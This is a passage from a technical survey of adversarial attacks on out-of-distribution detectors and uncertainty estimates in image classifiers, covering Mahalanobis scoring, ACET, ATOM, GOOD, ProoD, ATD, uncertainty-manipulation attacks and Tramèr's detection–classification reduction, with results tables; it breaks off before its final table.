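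Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed one score for both outliers and attacked inputs. It works with any trained softmax classifier. The defender takes the features $f(x)$ of the classifier's next-to-last layer, computes their mean $\mu_c$ for each class in the training data, and estimates one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes together. The score is

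$$M(x) = \max_c \; -(f(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x) - \mu_c)$$

The score is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, so a low score indicates an unfamiliar input. The distance accounts for how much each feature normally varies. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25. An input two units from the mean along the first feature has a squared distance of 4/4 = 1, but an input two units away along the second has a squared distance of 4/0.25 = 16. The squared Euclidean distance is 4 for both.

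If the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with a shared covariance, the class probabilities have exactly the form of a softmax. Lee and colleagues reasoned that the features of a softmax classifier might therefore be roughly Gaussian. Other distributions can also lead to a softmax, so the features need not be Gaussian, but assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as using the original classifier.

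They added two refinements. Before scoring an image, the detector moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases $M(x)$, which separated familiar images from outliers more clearly. It also computes a score at several layers and combines them with weights from a logistic regression. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, with thresholds set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the basic score rejected 54.5% of SVHN house numbers and the refined version rejected 96.4%. A threshold on the highest softmax probability rejected 32.5%.

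The next table shows how well the method detected attacks on the same classifier, measured by AUROC, when the only attacks in the logistic regression's training data were FGSM examples. The density baseline combines Feinman and colleagues' density feature with the highest softmax probability. Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from an input.

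| Detector | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density and softmax confidence | 0.835 | 0.162 | 0.768 | 0.563 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 0.997 | 0.954 | 0.719 | 0.775 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.999 | 0.989 | 0.781 | 0.939 |

The density baseline ranked most BIM images as safer than clean ones, probably because BIM makes the classifier very confident and FGSM does not. The Mahalanobis score did not reverse the ranking in this way. When the regression was trained and tested on the same attack, its AUROC was 0.916 against DeepFool and 0.958 against Carlini-Wagner. The paper's introduction describes the 0.958 as a detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate, but the results table lists it as an AUROC.

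The framework uses the same method for outliers and attacks, but in the main experiments Lee and colleagues tuned the layer weights and other settings separately for each kind of outlier or attack. When they tuned on FGSM examples instead, the share of SVHN images that the CIFAR-10 detector rejected fell from 96.4% to 75.8%. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, the share fell from 91.9% to 41.9%. Attacked images therefore seem to be an imperfect substitute for natural outliers for tuning.

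*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) repeated the tests with a version of the score that ignores the classes. This version detected outliers and attacked images about as well as the original, and a version trained on FGSM also generalised to other attacks. The score therefore seems to work by detecting unusual features rather than uncertainty about the class, which could explain why it works on images that the classifier gets confidently wrong.

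All these attacks targeted the classifier alone. An attacker could also target the detector's score, because it is a differentiable function of the input and the detector's own pre-processing step already uses the gradient the attacker would need. In *ATOM*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) altered outliers so that a CIFAR-10 detector based on the Mahalanobis score would treat them as in-distribution, and its AUROC fell from 0.903 to 0.125. An attacker who starts from a genuine photograph must also cause a wrong label, which is harder, but the score itself does not prevent it.

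### Confidence far from the training data

Many OOD detectors use the classifier's own confidence as the score, on the assumption that it falls as inputs become less familiar. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that confidence rises instead in ReLU networks, the most common kind of network.

A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its raw outputs are linear functions of the input. Multiplying an input by a growing factor $\alpha$ eventually moves it into a region that extends to infinity, where it stays. From then on, the gap between the two highest outputs grows steadily with $\alpha$. With two classes and a gap of $0.1\alpha$, confidence is 73% at $\alpha = 10$ and 99.995% at $\alpha = 100$. The gap grows this way in almost every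 direction, provided that no two classes have identical weights in the outer regions. Dividing the outputs by a constant before the softmax, a common way to correct overconfidence, only delays the rise in confidence.

Hein and colleagues proved that a network built from radial basis functions, which respond to the distance from stored points, gives nearly equal class probabilities far from the training data. A Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel behaves similarly, since its variance returns to the prior value there.

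Pixels have a limited range, so the theorem does not apply directly to valid images, but the same construction can still make image classifiers overconfident. Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of random noise images until a CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8.1. After they clipped the pixels back to the valid range, the network was still over 95% confident on 99.9% of the images.

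Their remedy was to train the network to be uncertain about noise. Confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA) adds noise images to each training batch and penalises confident predictions on them. Adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET) applies the penalty to the worst image within a budget around each noise image:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(x_i, y_i) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_z\left[\max_{\|u - z\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \max_k \log p_k(u)\right]$$

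The first term is the usual classification loss. In the second, $z$ is a noise image, $p_k(u)$ is the probability of class $k$ for an image $u$ near $z$, and PGD approximates the maximum. Hein and colleagues used $\epsilon = 0.3$ with 40 PGD steps in training and 200 in testing. The table gives AUROC for networks trained on CIFAR-10, with confidence as the score.

| Images to detect | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
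|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.856 | 0.850 | 0.852 |
| SVHN | 0.850 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
| Noise | 0.827 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Attacked noise | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.999 |
| Attacked CIFAR-10 images | 0.034 | 0.014 | 0.512 |

CEDA removed the network's confidence on plain noise, but a small change to the noise restored it. Only ACET withstood that attack. Its test error was 8.44%, lower than the 8.87% for ordinary training. Neither method helped with CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those in CIFAR-10 much more than noise does.

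The last row of the table covers ordinary adversarial examples, made with a budget of 0.1. ACET's training included none of these, yet on CIFAR-10 it raised the AUROC for detecting them from 0.034 to 0.512, which is still only about chance. On SVHN the AUROC reached 0.778. Training a network to be uncertain about outliers therefore does affect its confidence on attacked images.

### Training on the hardest outliers

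Noise is a poor model of the outliers a camera is likely to capture. Outlier Exposure instead uses a large collection of real images from outside the task and trains the classifier to give every class a similar probability on them. This greatly improves ordinary OOD detection but offers almost no protection against attack. In Chen and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a detector set to reject 5% of in-distribution images accepted 3.66% of unaltered outliers and 99.94% of attacked ones.

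Adversarial training with informative outlier mining (ATOM) adds an extra class for outliers and trains on those that are hard for the network to recognise. At the start of each pass through the training data, it draws 400,000 images from the outlier collection and sorts them by the network's probability for the outlier class. For CIFAR-10, it skips the 50,000 images with the lowest probabilities and trains on the next 100,000. For CIFAR-100, it skips the lowest 200,000. It also applies a PGD attack to half the outliers in each batch to lower their outlier probability.

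On CIFAR-10, ATOM accepted 1.69% of unaltered outliers and 20.55% of attacked ones, compared with 12.28% and 74.45% for ACET. Removing the PGD attacks from ATOM's training raised the share of attacked outliers accepted by 79 percentage points, and choosing the training outliers at random raised it by about 24 points.

ATOM and ACET performed much worse in later tests. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) retrained both methods on CIFAR-10 and attacked SVHN outliers with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.01. The AUROC was 0.241 for ATOM and 0.046 for ACET. The original models did even worse, so the retraining does not explain the low scores.

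But the same three researchers had earlier measured an AUROC of 0.880 for ACET on SVHN outliers at the same budget, using a different network and outlier collection. Meinke and colleagues found that training with either method gave inconsistent results and sometimes almost no robustness. On CIFAR-100, for example, their ATOM model reached an AUROC of 0.670 on attacked SVHN images, but its classification accuracy was 68.3%, nine percentage points below an ordinary network's.

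These detectors are also unusually hard to test. Training a network to have low confidence around every outlier makes its output nearly flat there, so PGD may have no gradient to follow. Meinke and colleagues therefore started their attacks from several points, including a lower-contrast version of the image, and added an attack that does not use gradients. They still thought a better attack might lower ATOM's scores further. The same doubt applies to any result that relies on known attacks failing.

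### Proving a limit on confidence

A certified bound avoids this problem because it limits what any attack within the budget can achieve. The simplest technique, interval bound propagation, keeps track of the highest and lowest value that each unit in the network could take. For a layer with weights $W$ and offsets $b$, the upper limits are

$$\overline{z} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{+}\,\overline{z}_{\text{prev}} + W^{-}\,\underline{z}_{\text{prev}} + b\right)$$

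where $W^+$ contains the positive weights, $W^-$ contains the negative ones, and $\overline{z}_{\text{prev}}$ and $\underline{z}_{\text{prev}}$ are the limits from the layer before. An output is highest when inputs with positive weights are at their upper limits and inputs with negative weights are at their lower limits. Swapping the limits gives the lowest value.

An example is a single linear layer with two classes and the input (0.5, 0.2). Weights of (2, −1) give the difference between the two classes' raw outputs, or logits, which is 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8 without an attack, for a confidence of 0.69. If an attacker can move each input value by up to 0.1, the difference can range from 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 to 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1, so the confidence can rise to at most 0.75. A defender who rejects predictions with confidence below 0.8 would know that no attack within this limit could get the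 input accepted.

The bound is exact for one layer but can be too loose for several. Suppose two hidden units always have the same value, somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the units as independent and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors accumulate, so the bounds for an ordinary deep network are usually too wide to be useful.

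Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein dealt with this in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) by training the network to have narrow bounds. Their method, guaranteed out-of-distribution detection (GOOD), computes an upper bound on the difference between every pair of logits for each training outlier and reduces the largest of these bounds. If no logit can exceed another by more than 0.5 in a problem with ten classes, the confidence is at most $e^{0.5}/10$, or about 16%.

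The table covers classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 images as outliers and an attack budget of 0.01. "Guaranteed AUROC" is a lower bound on the AUROC under any attack on the outliers within that budget.

| Method | Classification accuracy | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, attacked | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90.1% | 0.843 | 0.130 | 0 |
| Outlier Exposure | 90.7% | 0.924 | 0.110 | 0 |
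| ACET | 89.3% | 0.907 | 0.745 | 0 |
| GOOD, 80% of outliers | 90.1% | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |
| GOOD, all outliers | 90.1% | 0.700 | 0.547 | 0.542 |

When GOOD applied the bound to all training outliers, the guarantee was just above chance, but ordinary detection was worse than with no special training. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute this to their outlier collection, which still contained images of CIFAR-10 classes. The network could satisfy the bound on those images only by losing confidence in genuine CIFAR-10 images. Applying the bound to the easiest 80% of outliers restored most of the ordinary detection performance, but the guarantee fell below chance.

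Results were much better when the outliers looked very different from the training data. For a classifier of SVHN house numbers, the guaranteed AUROC at a budget of 0.03 was 0.981 with CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers, and accuracy was 96.3%, slightly higher than an ordinary network's. For MNIST digits at a budget of 0.3, the guaranteed AUROC was 0.780 with clothing as outliers but only 0.033 with handwritten letters. Without an attack, the same network separated letters from digits with an AUROC of 0.990, although it was not trained on letters.

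GOOD reached about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, similar to other networks of the same design, but deeper networks reach about 95%. The interval bounds GOOD relies on are too loose for those deeper networks. When Meinke and colleagues tried to train GOOD on CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed below 25%.

### Moving the guarantee into a separate network

Meinke and colleagues removed the limit on depth by dividing the work between two networks. In their system, ProoD, a small network estimates the probability $p(i \mid x)$ that an input is in-distribution, and only this network needs interval bounds. A classifier of any design estimates the class probabilities $p(y \mid x, i)$ on the assumption that the input is familiar. ProoD combines them as

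$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, i)\, p(i \mid x) + \frac{1}{K}\left(1 - p(i \mid x)\right)$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. If the small network considers an input foreign, the result is close to equal probabilities, whatever the classifier predicts. Suppose there are ten classes and interval bounds show that $p(i \mid x)$ cannot exceed 0.2 anywhere within the budget. Even if an attack makes the classifier completely certain, the final confidence is at most 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28.

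ProoD also removes the overconfidence far from the training data. The small network's final weights are all negative, and the units they multiply are never negative. As an input moves far away, these units normally grow, so the network's output falls without limit and $p(i \mid x)$ approaches zero. The proof requires at least one of these units to keep growing. Meinke and colleagues searched for directions in which none did, but found no such direction.

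The next table compares ProoD with Outlier Exposure at a budget of 0.01. The animal classifier uses nine groups of animals from ImageNet.

| Training data and outliers | Accuracy, Outlier Exposure | Accuracy, ProoD | AUROC without attack, Outlier Exposure | AUROC without attack, ProoD | Guaranteed AUROC, ProoD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 0.911 | 0.898 | 0.461 |
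| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 94.9% | 95.0% | 0.973 | 0.983 | 0.533 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 77.3% | 77.2% | 0.923 | 0.915 | 0.197 |
| Animals, flowers | 97.1% | 97.3% | 0.969 | 0.969 | 0.575 |
| Animals, aircraft | 97.1% | 97.3% | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.674 |

The guarantee barely reduces accuracy or the detection of ordinary outliers. It is also tight, since the strongest attacks brought the AUROC to within 1.4 percentage points of the guaranteed value. Attacks reduced the AUROC of Outlier Exposure, which has no guarantee, to almost zero.

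But the guarantee is weak, because with a guaranteed AUROC of 0.461, an attacked outlier can look more familiar than a genuine photograph more than half the time. This is partly due to a setting for how common outliers are assumed to be. The small network is trained as if half of all inputs were outliers, which makes it very likely to classify an input as one. For CIFAR-10, Meinke and colleagues multiplied the odds that an input is familiar by about 20. This protects ordinary performance but makes it easier for attacked outliers to pass as familiar. For CIFAR-100 outliers, the small network alone had a higher guaranteed AUROC of 0.571, but its AUROC without an attack was only 0.629.

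A deployed detector also needs a threshold. Meinke and colleagues report that neither ProoD nor any other current method provides a useful provable limit on the share of attacked outliers that get through when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. ProoD's guarantees therefore improve the worst-case ranking of inputs but are not yet enough for a practical filter.

### When the attacker alters familiar inputs

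Neither GOOD nor ProoD guarantees anything about altered in-distribution inputs. An attacker could still alter a genuine photograph so that the detector rejects it or the classifier confidently mislabels it. A certified OOD detector therefore does not defend against ordinary adversarial examples.

Meinke and colleagues deliberately did not design ProoD to be robust to attacks on familiar inputs. A photograph with a little camera noise is still familiar, but they argue that some other changes of the same size make an image so untypical that a detector should reject it. Robustness on familiar inputs also usually reduces accuracy. A defender who accepts that loss can combine ProoD with an adversarially trained classifier. The combination detected OOD inputs better than that classifier alone, both with and without attacks.

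Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) take the opposite view in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, arguing that a detector should give the same answer before and after a small change because the change does not alter what the image shows. Their requirement seems more practical for a system that sends rejected inputs to a person, because an attacker could otherwise flood the reviewers with genuine images.

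*Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) had already introduced ALOE, a method that addresses attacks on both familiar images and outliers. It uses adversarial training on the familiar images and trains the classifier to give attacked outliers equal probabilities for every class. On CIFAR-10, the paper found that attacks raised the share of outliers accepted by the best earlier detector from 4.17% to 99.02%. ALOE did much better, but the attack budget was only 1/255.

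Azizmalayeri and colleagues retested such defences with PGD attacks at 8/255 that targeted the detection score. They attacked the in-distribution inputs and the outliers separately, then both together, whereas Feng and colleagues altered only the outliers in their tests of Bayesian networks. The table gives AUROC for detectors trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over eight sets of outliers. The first two rows use a vision transformer, which was among the best detectors when there was no attack.

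| Detector | No attack | Familiar images attacked | Outliers attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, Mahalanobis score | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| Transformer, softmax confidence | 0.975 | 0.448 | 0.172 | 0.002 |
| ATOM | 0.983 | 0.156 | 0.447 | 0.067 |
| ALOE, softmax confidence | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| ATD | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

An AUROC of zero means the detector scored every altered outlier as more familiar than every altered CIFAR-10 photograph. Attacking both the outliers and the photographs is a severe test, since the attacker can lower one score and raise the other, which in effect doubles the budget. But most detectors did worse than chance even when the attacker altered only one of the two.

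Results also depended on whether the attack targeted the classifier or the detector. The earlier open-set adversarial defence (OSAD) had been tested only against attacks on the classifier, which overstated its detector's robustness. Its detection AUROC was 0.813 under such an attack, but fell to 0.544 when Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked the detector itself.

The last row of the table shows their own method, the adversarially trained discriminator (ATD). A generator network produces imitation features, and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from the features of familiar images. Training also includes real outliers from a dataset of food photographs. It applies PGD to the familiar images and the real outliers, but not to the generated features, because the generator is already trained to fool the discriminator. The features come from a separate, adversarially trained classifier.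 With features from an ordinary classifier, the AUROC was only 0.029 when both familiar images and outliers were attacked.

Without an attack, ATD's robustness lowered its AUROC to 0.943, compared with 0.995 for the transformer. Adversarial training usually lowers classification accuracy too, so a system that also uses ATD's feature network as its classifier would probably make more mistakes on clean images. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, ATD scored 0.877 without an attack and 0.553 when both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images were attacked, which is little better than chance. The evaluation used 100-step PGD attacks and attacks transferred from other models, but it provides no certified bound.

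More recent detectors have recovered more of the lost performance. *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (2024) introduced AROS, which draws on the theory of systems that return to a stable state after a small disturbance. The paper's comparison on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST also includes RODEO, another robust detector. The table gives the AUROC results from that comparison, without and with an attack.

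| Detector | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, attacked | Fashion-MNIST, no attack | Fashion-MNIST, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM | 0.748 | 0.041 | 0.643 | 0.042 |
| ALOE | 0.795 | 0.373 | 0.726 | 0.285 |
| ATD | 0.687 | 0.565 | 0.596 | 0.421 |
| RODEO | 0.972 | 0.850 | 0.877 | 0.653 |
| AROS | 0.944 | 0.863 | 0.841 | 0.726 |

AROS beat RODEO by about one percentage point on attacked MNIST images and seven on attacked Fashion-MNIST images, but was about three points worse on each dataset without an attack. Both did far better than ATD, which in this comparison was a mediocre detector even without an attack. According to the paper, including outliers very different from the training data, such as MNIST digits for a CIFAR-10 detector, makes a method look more robust. MNIST is one of the eight outlier sets behind ATD's average of 0.693, so ATD may do worse on harder outliers.

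*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) approaches robust OOD detection with a form of smoothing, which had already helped Dirichlet-based models.

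## Attacks aimed at the uncertainty score and the effect of adversarial training

In most of the attacks described so far, the attacker wanted a wrong label or an accepted outlier, and the uncertainty score was an obstacle. But people and programs use the score to decide which answers to trust, so an attacker can do harm by corrupting it even if every predicted label stays the same.

### Three aims

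| Aim | Change to the score | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Make a wrong answer look certain | Lower uncertainty on errors and outliers | The system acts on answers that someone should have checked |
| Make a right answer look doubtful | Higher uncertainty on correct answers | Reviewers waste time on good answers, or stop using the system |
| Spoil the ranking of answers by confidence | Higher uncertainty on correct answers, lower on wrong ones, with all labels unchanged | The answers that look safest contain most of the errors |

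In 2023, Ledda and colleagues distinguished over-confidence attacks, which lower the uncertainty and damage a system's integrity, from under-confidence attacks, which raise the uncertainty and damage the system's availability.

Attackers can overload reviewers only if the system can reject inputs, so the defence itself creates this weakness. Suppose a hospital's model refers scans to a doctor when their uncertainty exceeds a threshold, and 50 of 1,000 scans normally do. If an attacker raises the uncertainty of 100 more scans above the threshold, the doctor has 150 to check, even though the model's diagnoses are as accurate as before.

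Carlini and Wagner's attack on dropout and Feng and colleagues' attack on Bayesian networks both aimed to make a wrong answer look certain. Grosse and colleagues aimed specifically for over 95% confidence in the wrong class, with uncertainty no higher than on the original input.

### Lowering uncertainty whatever the answer

Ledda and colleagues studied an attacker who wants low uncertainty and does not care whether the label is right, so does not need to know the correct answers. The attack does harm on inputs that the model already gets wrong and on out-of-distribution inputs. In one of their examples, a tool counts people in a crowd from video. In poor light, it may count too few, but it should also report a wide margin of error. If an attacker narrows that margin, the police may trust a count that is far too low.

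An attacker can lower uncertainty more easily when the label does not have to change. By reinforcing the class the model already predicts, the attacker avoids moving the image across the decision boundary, where uncertainty peaks. Ledda and colleagues report that such attacks manipulated uncertainty more effectively than attacks that also tried to cause a wrong label.

The study covers dropout, deep ensembles and single-pass methods. One single-pass method, deterministic uncertainty quantification, learns a centre for each class and uses the distance to the nearest centre as the uncertainty. The same distance determines the predicted class, so an attack that moves an input to the wrong centre also lowers its uncertainty, without any extra change to the input.

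In semantic segmentation, reinforcing the predicted labels leaves high uncertainty along the edges of objects, where the label changes abruptly. Ledda and colleagues removed these edges by making the network assign the same class to every pixel. A person would probably notice that the resulting map is blank, but a detector that relies on mean entropy would not flag it.

The 2023 paper describes the under-confidence attack but does not implement it.

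### Moving the entropy of a Bayesian network in both directions

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, tested attacks that raise the uncertainty score and attacks that lower it. They trained a Bayesian neural network on MNIST digits with variational inference and took out-of-distribution images from notMNIST, which contains the letters A to J in the same format. Without an attack, the network's predictive entropy was low for digits and high for letters.

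With an $L_2$ budget of 0.5, raising the entropy of the digits made the network nearly useless for distinguishing them from letters. Lowering the entropy of the letters was harder, but at the same budget it also removed almost all of the difference between the two. Arce and colleagues then mixed equal numbers of digits and letters, kept the images with the lowest entropy and measured accuracy on them. Under attack, accuracy fell sharply however many images they kept.

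They do not explain why raising entropy was easier. One likely reason is that the attacker only has to move a digit close to a boundary between classes, whereas lowering the entropy of a letter requires making the sampled networks agree confidently on one digit. If raising entropy is also easier in other settings, an attacker could overload reviewers with smaller changes than are needed to get an outlier accepted.

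If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.5 spread evenly over an MNIST image alters each pixel by less than 0.02. However, the network had only two hidden layers of ten units each, so it may have been unusually easy to manipulate.

Arce and colleagues also attacked models that predict a number. For one wine, they tried to double the predicted quality and make the prediction less certain. The attack raised the model's probability of a quality above 7.5 from nearly zero to over 0.9.

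A linear regression with constant noise was harder to make uncertain. The attacker cannot change the noise, so they can only increase epistemic uncertainty by moving the input away from the training data. A large training set leaves little epistemic uncertainty to exploit. Even with only ten training points, a large change to the input did not raise the variance to the attacker's target of four times its original value. A classifier is more vulnerable because a small change can make an image look ambiguous.

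In the wine experiments, attackers who did not know the network's architecture did almost as well at shifting the predicted value as those who knew everything. When attackers targeted the whole predictive distribution, including its spread, the only restriction that clearly weakened the attack was limiting them to the seven least informative of the 11 features.

### Spoiling the ranking without changing a label

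*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes a company that lends only to the applicants its model is most confident will repay. The company also monitors the model's accuracy, because an ordinary adversarial attack would reduce it. An attacker can avoid this check by lowering the model's confidence in correct predictions and raising it in wrong ones, without changing any predicted label. The company would then lend to the wrong people without seeing any drop in accuracy.

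To measure the damage, Galil and El-Yaniv rank the predictions by confidence and compute the error rate among the answered inputs at every possible coverage (here the share of inputs answered). The average of these error rates is the area under the risk-coverage curve. A random ranking gives an average equal to the network's overall error rate, $e$. The worst ranking puts all the errors first, which gives

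$$e\left(1 + \ln\frac{1}{e}\right)$$

The table gives this average in per cent for ImageNet classifiers that use softmax confidence. The attacker has full access to the network, and the budgets are measured in the $L_\infty$ norm on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The last column is calculated with the formula above.

| Network | Overall error rate | No attack | Budget 0.0005 | Budget 0.005 | Worst possible |
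|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 24.0 | 7.0 | 26.9 | 55.5 | 58.2 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 22.3 | 6.9 | 29.2 | 55.3 | 55.8 |
| MobileNetV2 | 28.2 | 9.0 | 37.7 | 62.5 | 63.8 |
| DenseNet161 | 22.9 | 6.7 | 26.1 | 52.2 | 56.6 |
| VGG16 | 26.5 | 8.1 | 36.2 | 57.2 | 61.7 |

Even the smaller budget made ranking predictions by confidence worse than ranking them at random for every network. At a budget of 0.005, the ranking was close to the worst possible. If a user kept only EfficientNetB0's 20% most confident predictions, almost all of them would be wrong.

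These budgets are tiny because no image has to cross a decision boundary. The smallest step in an 8-bit image is about 0.004, so a budget of 0.005 lets each value change by only one step. Saving the image in an 8-bit format would erase a change of 0.0005, so the results at that budget apply only to an attacker who can send unrounded values to the network.

Attacks made without access to the target network's internals also raised the error substantially. Galil and El-Yaniv computed the input changes on ten substitute ResNet50 networks and queried the target only for its labels. At a budget of 0.005, the average error rose from 7.0% to 43.7% on another ResNet50 and from 6.9% to 18.5% on EfficientNetB0. The attack probably worked better on the ResNet50 because the substitutes had the same architecture.

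Ensembles helped most against the smallest changes. When the attacker had full access and a budget of 0.0005, the average error was 13.4% for an ensemble of ten ResNet50 networks and 26.9% for a single network. At a budget of 0.005, the errors were 51.1% and 55.5%.

Monte Carlo dropout gave little protection against an attacker with full access, even when the attack ignored dropout. In one test on MobileNetV2, the defender measured uncertainty by the predictive entropy over 30 dropout passes. At a budget of 0.005, attacking the softmax confidence with dropout switched off produced an average error of 62.3%, compared with 58.8% for attacking the entropy itself. The result was similar when the defender used the variance across passes, so an attacker may not need to know which uncertainty score the defender has chosen.

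Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked SelectiveNet, a network trained to decide which inputs to answer. One version answered 77.8% of CIFAR-10 images, with an error rate of 0.67% on those answers. The attack raised this to 8.29%, which is higher than the 6.46% error rate the network would have had if it had answered every image. This happened because almost every mistake was now among the answered images.

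This attacker has to know which predictions are correct, which may be difficult at scale. A second accurate model could supply most of the correct labels. Someone who only wants to bankrupt the lender could skip this step and raise the model's confidence whenever it predicts that an applicant will repay.

### Why a robust detector implies a robust classifier

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, showed that rejecting an attacked input is closer in difficulty to classifying it correctly than it seems. *USAD* tests batches rather than single images partly because of this result.

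Take a genuine input $x$ with the correct label $y$, and a system that consists of a classifier and a detector. The system is robust at distance $\epsilon$ around $x$ if it accepts $x$ and labels it $y$, and if it either rejects every other input within $\epsilon$ or labels it $y$. Tramèr's reduction turns this system into a classifier that never rejects anything:

1. The attacker changes $x$ into $\hat x$, which is at most $\epsilon/2$ away.
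2. The new classifier searches all inputs within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the detector accepts. The search must succeed, because $x$ itself is one of them.
3. Suppose it finds an accepted input $z$. The distance from $x$ to $z$ is at most $\epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$.
4. Because the original system is robust at $\epsilon$ and accepted $z$, it must give $z$ the label $y$. The new classifier returns that label.

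The new classifier is therefore correct under any attack of size up to $\epsilon/2$. If the original system is robust to attacks of size up to $\epsilon$ on 90% of inputs, the new classifier has at least 90% accuracy under attacks of up to half that size.

The full search is infeasible because, with $\epsilon/2 = 4/255$ on a CIFAR-10 image, each of the 3,072 values can take up to nine settings, which gives up to about $10^{2931}$ images. Following a gradient would be faster, but it might not find an input the detector accepts.

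The reduction is still a useful check on strong claims. If a paper reports that its CIFAR-10 system is robust at 16/255 for 90% of images, the claim implies that a classifier exists with 90% accuracy under attack at 8/255. The best of the 15 robust classifiers discussed below reaches about 71%. Either the paper has made a large advance in robust classification or, more probably, its attacks were too weak.

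This does not prove that the claim is false, because a robust classifier that is too slow to run may well exist. Detection could also be useful in practice if it does quickly what the implied classifier can only do slowly. A more modest claim may imply nothing surprising, since robustness at $\epsilon/2$ is easier to achieve than at $\epsilon$. The reduction also doesn't apply to a detector that works only against attackers who are unaware of it, because it does not meet the definition of robustness.

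The definition also ignores attacks meant to overload reviewers, since a system that rejects every slightly altered photograph can count as perfectly robust.

The reduction also works in the other direction. A classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector by accepting an input only if every point within $\epsilon/2$ of it gets the same label. A genuine input passes this test. If an attacker moves $x$ by up to $\epsilon$, the midpoint between the original and the altered input is within $\epsilon/2$ of both, so the classifier labels the midpoint $y$. The altered input is then either rejected or labelled $y$. This detector is also too slow to run in full, but it suggests that making a classifier more robust could make detection more reliable.

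### The argument that robust classifiers have steadier uncertainty

Adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples generated during training, is the standard way to make a classifier robust. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller et al., 2024) argues that this training also protects the uncertainty score, without any defence designed for that purpose.

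They measure protection by the uncertainty span, the difference between the highest and lowest entropy that an attacker can produce by changing an input within the budget. If an attacker can lower an image's entropy to 0.2 nats or raise it to 0.9, the span is 0.7 nats. The smaller the span, the less an attacker can shift the entropy to achieve any of the three aims.

The theoretical argument covers two classes and unlimited training data. Suppose a fraction $z$ of identical inputs belong to class A. Ordinary training minimises the loss when the model gives A a probability of exactly $z$. In adversarial training, the attacker lowers the probability of whichever label is correct by some amount $\beta$. If the model gives A a probability of $\alpha$ before the attack, the average loss is

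$$-z\log(\alpha - \beta) - (1-z)\log(1 - \alpha - \beta)$$

and it is lowest at

$$\alpha = z - \beta(2z - 1)$$

This moves the prediction towards even odds. With $z = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the model gives A a probability of 0.82 instead of 0.90, and its entropy rises from 0.325 to 0.471 nats. An adversarially trained model should therefore be underconfident.

Ledda and colleagues conclude that over-confidence attacks become harder, because the attacker has to lower the entropy from a higher starting point. Under-confidence attacks should also become harder. With two classes, entropy is highest at the decision boundary, so an attacker who cannot push an input there cannot maximise its entropy.

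Both steps have gaps. If adversarial training raises the entropy of every clean input, the defender will have to raise the rejection threshold too, which removes much of the advantage. An input can also have high entropy without a change of label. With two classes, predicted probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give an entropy of 0.688 nats, almost the maximum of 0.693. With ten classes, a prediction of 0.19 for one class and 0.09 for each of the others keeps its label but has 98% of the maximum entropy. Ledda and colleagues themselves treat the theory only as a guide, because it assumes two classes and training that reaches an equilibrium.

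### Results on robust classifiers

In the version published in *Pattern Recognition*, Ledda and colleagues measured the span of 23 classifiers from RobustBench, a public benchmark of robust models. They attacked 8,000 images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with 150 steps of PGD, using $L_\infty$ budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The table shows selected results. The last column gives the mean span divided by the highest possible entropy, which is 2.30 nats for CIFAR-10 and 6.91 for ImageNet.

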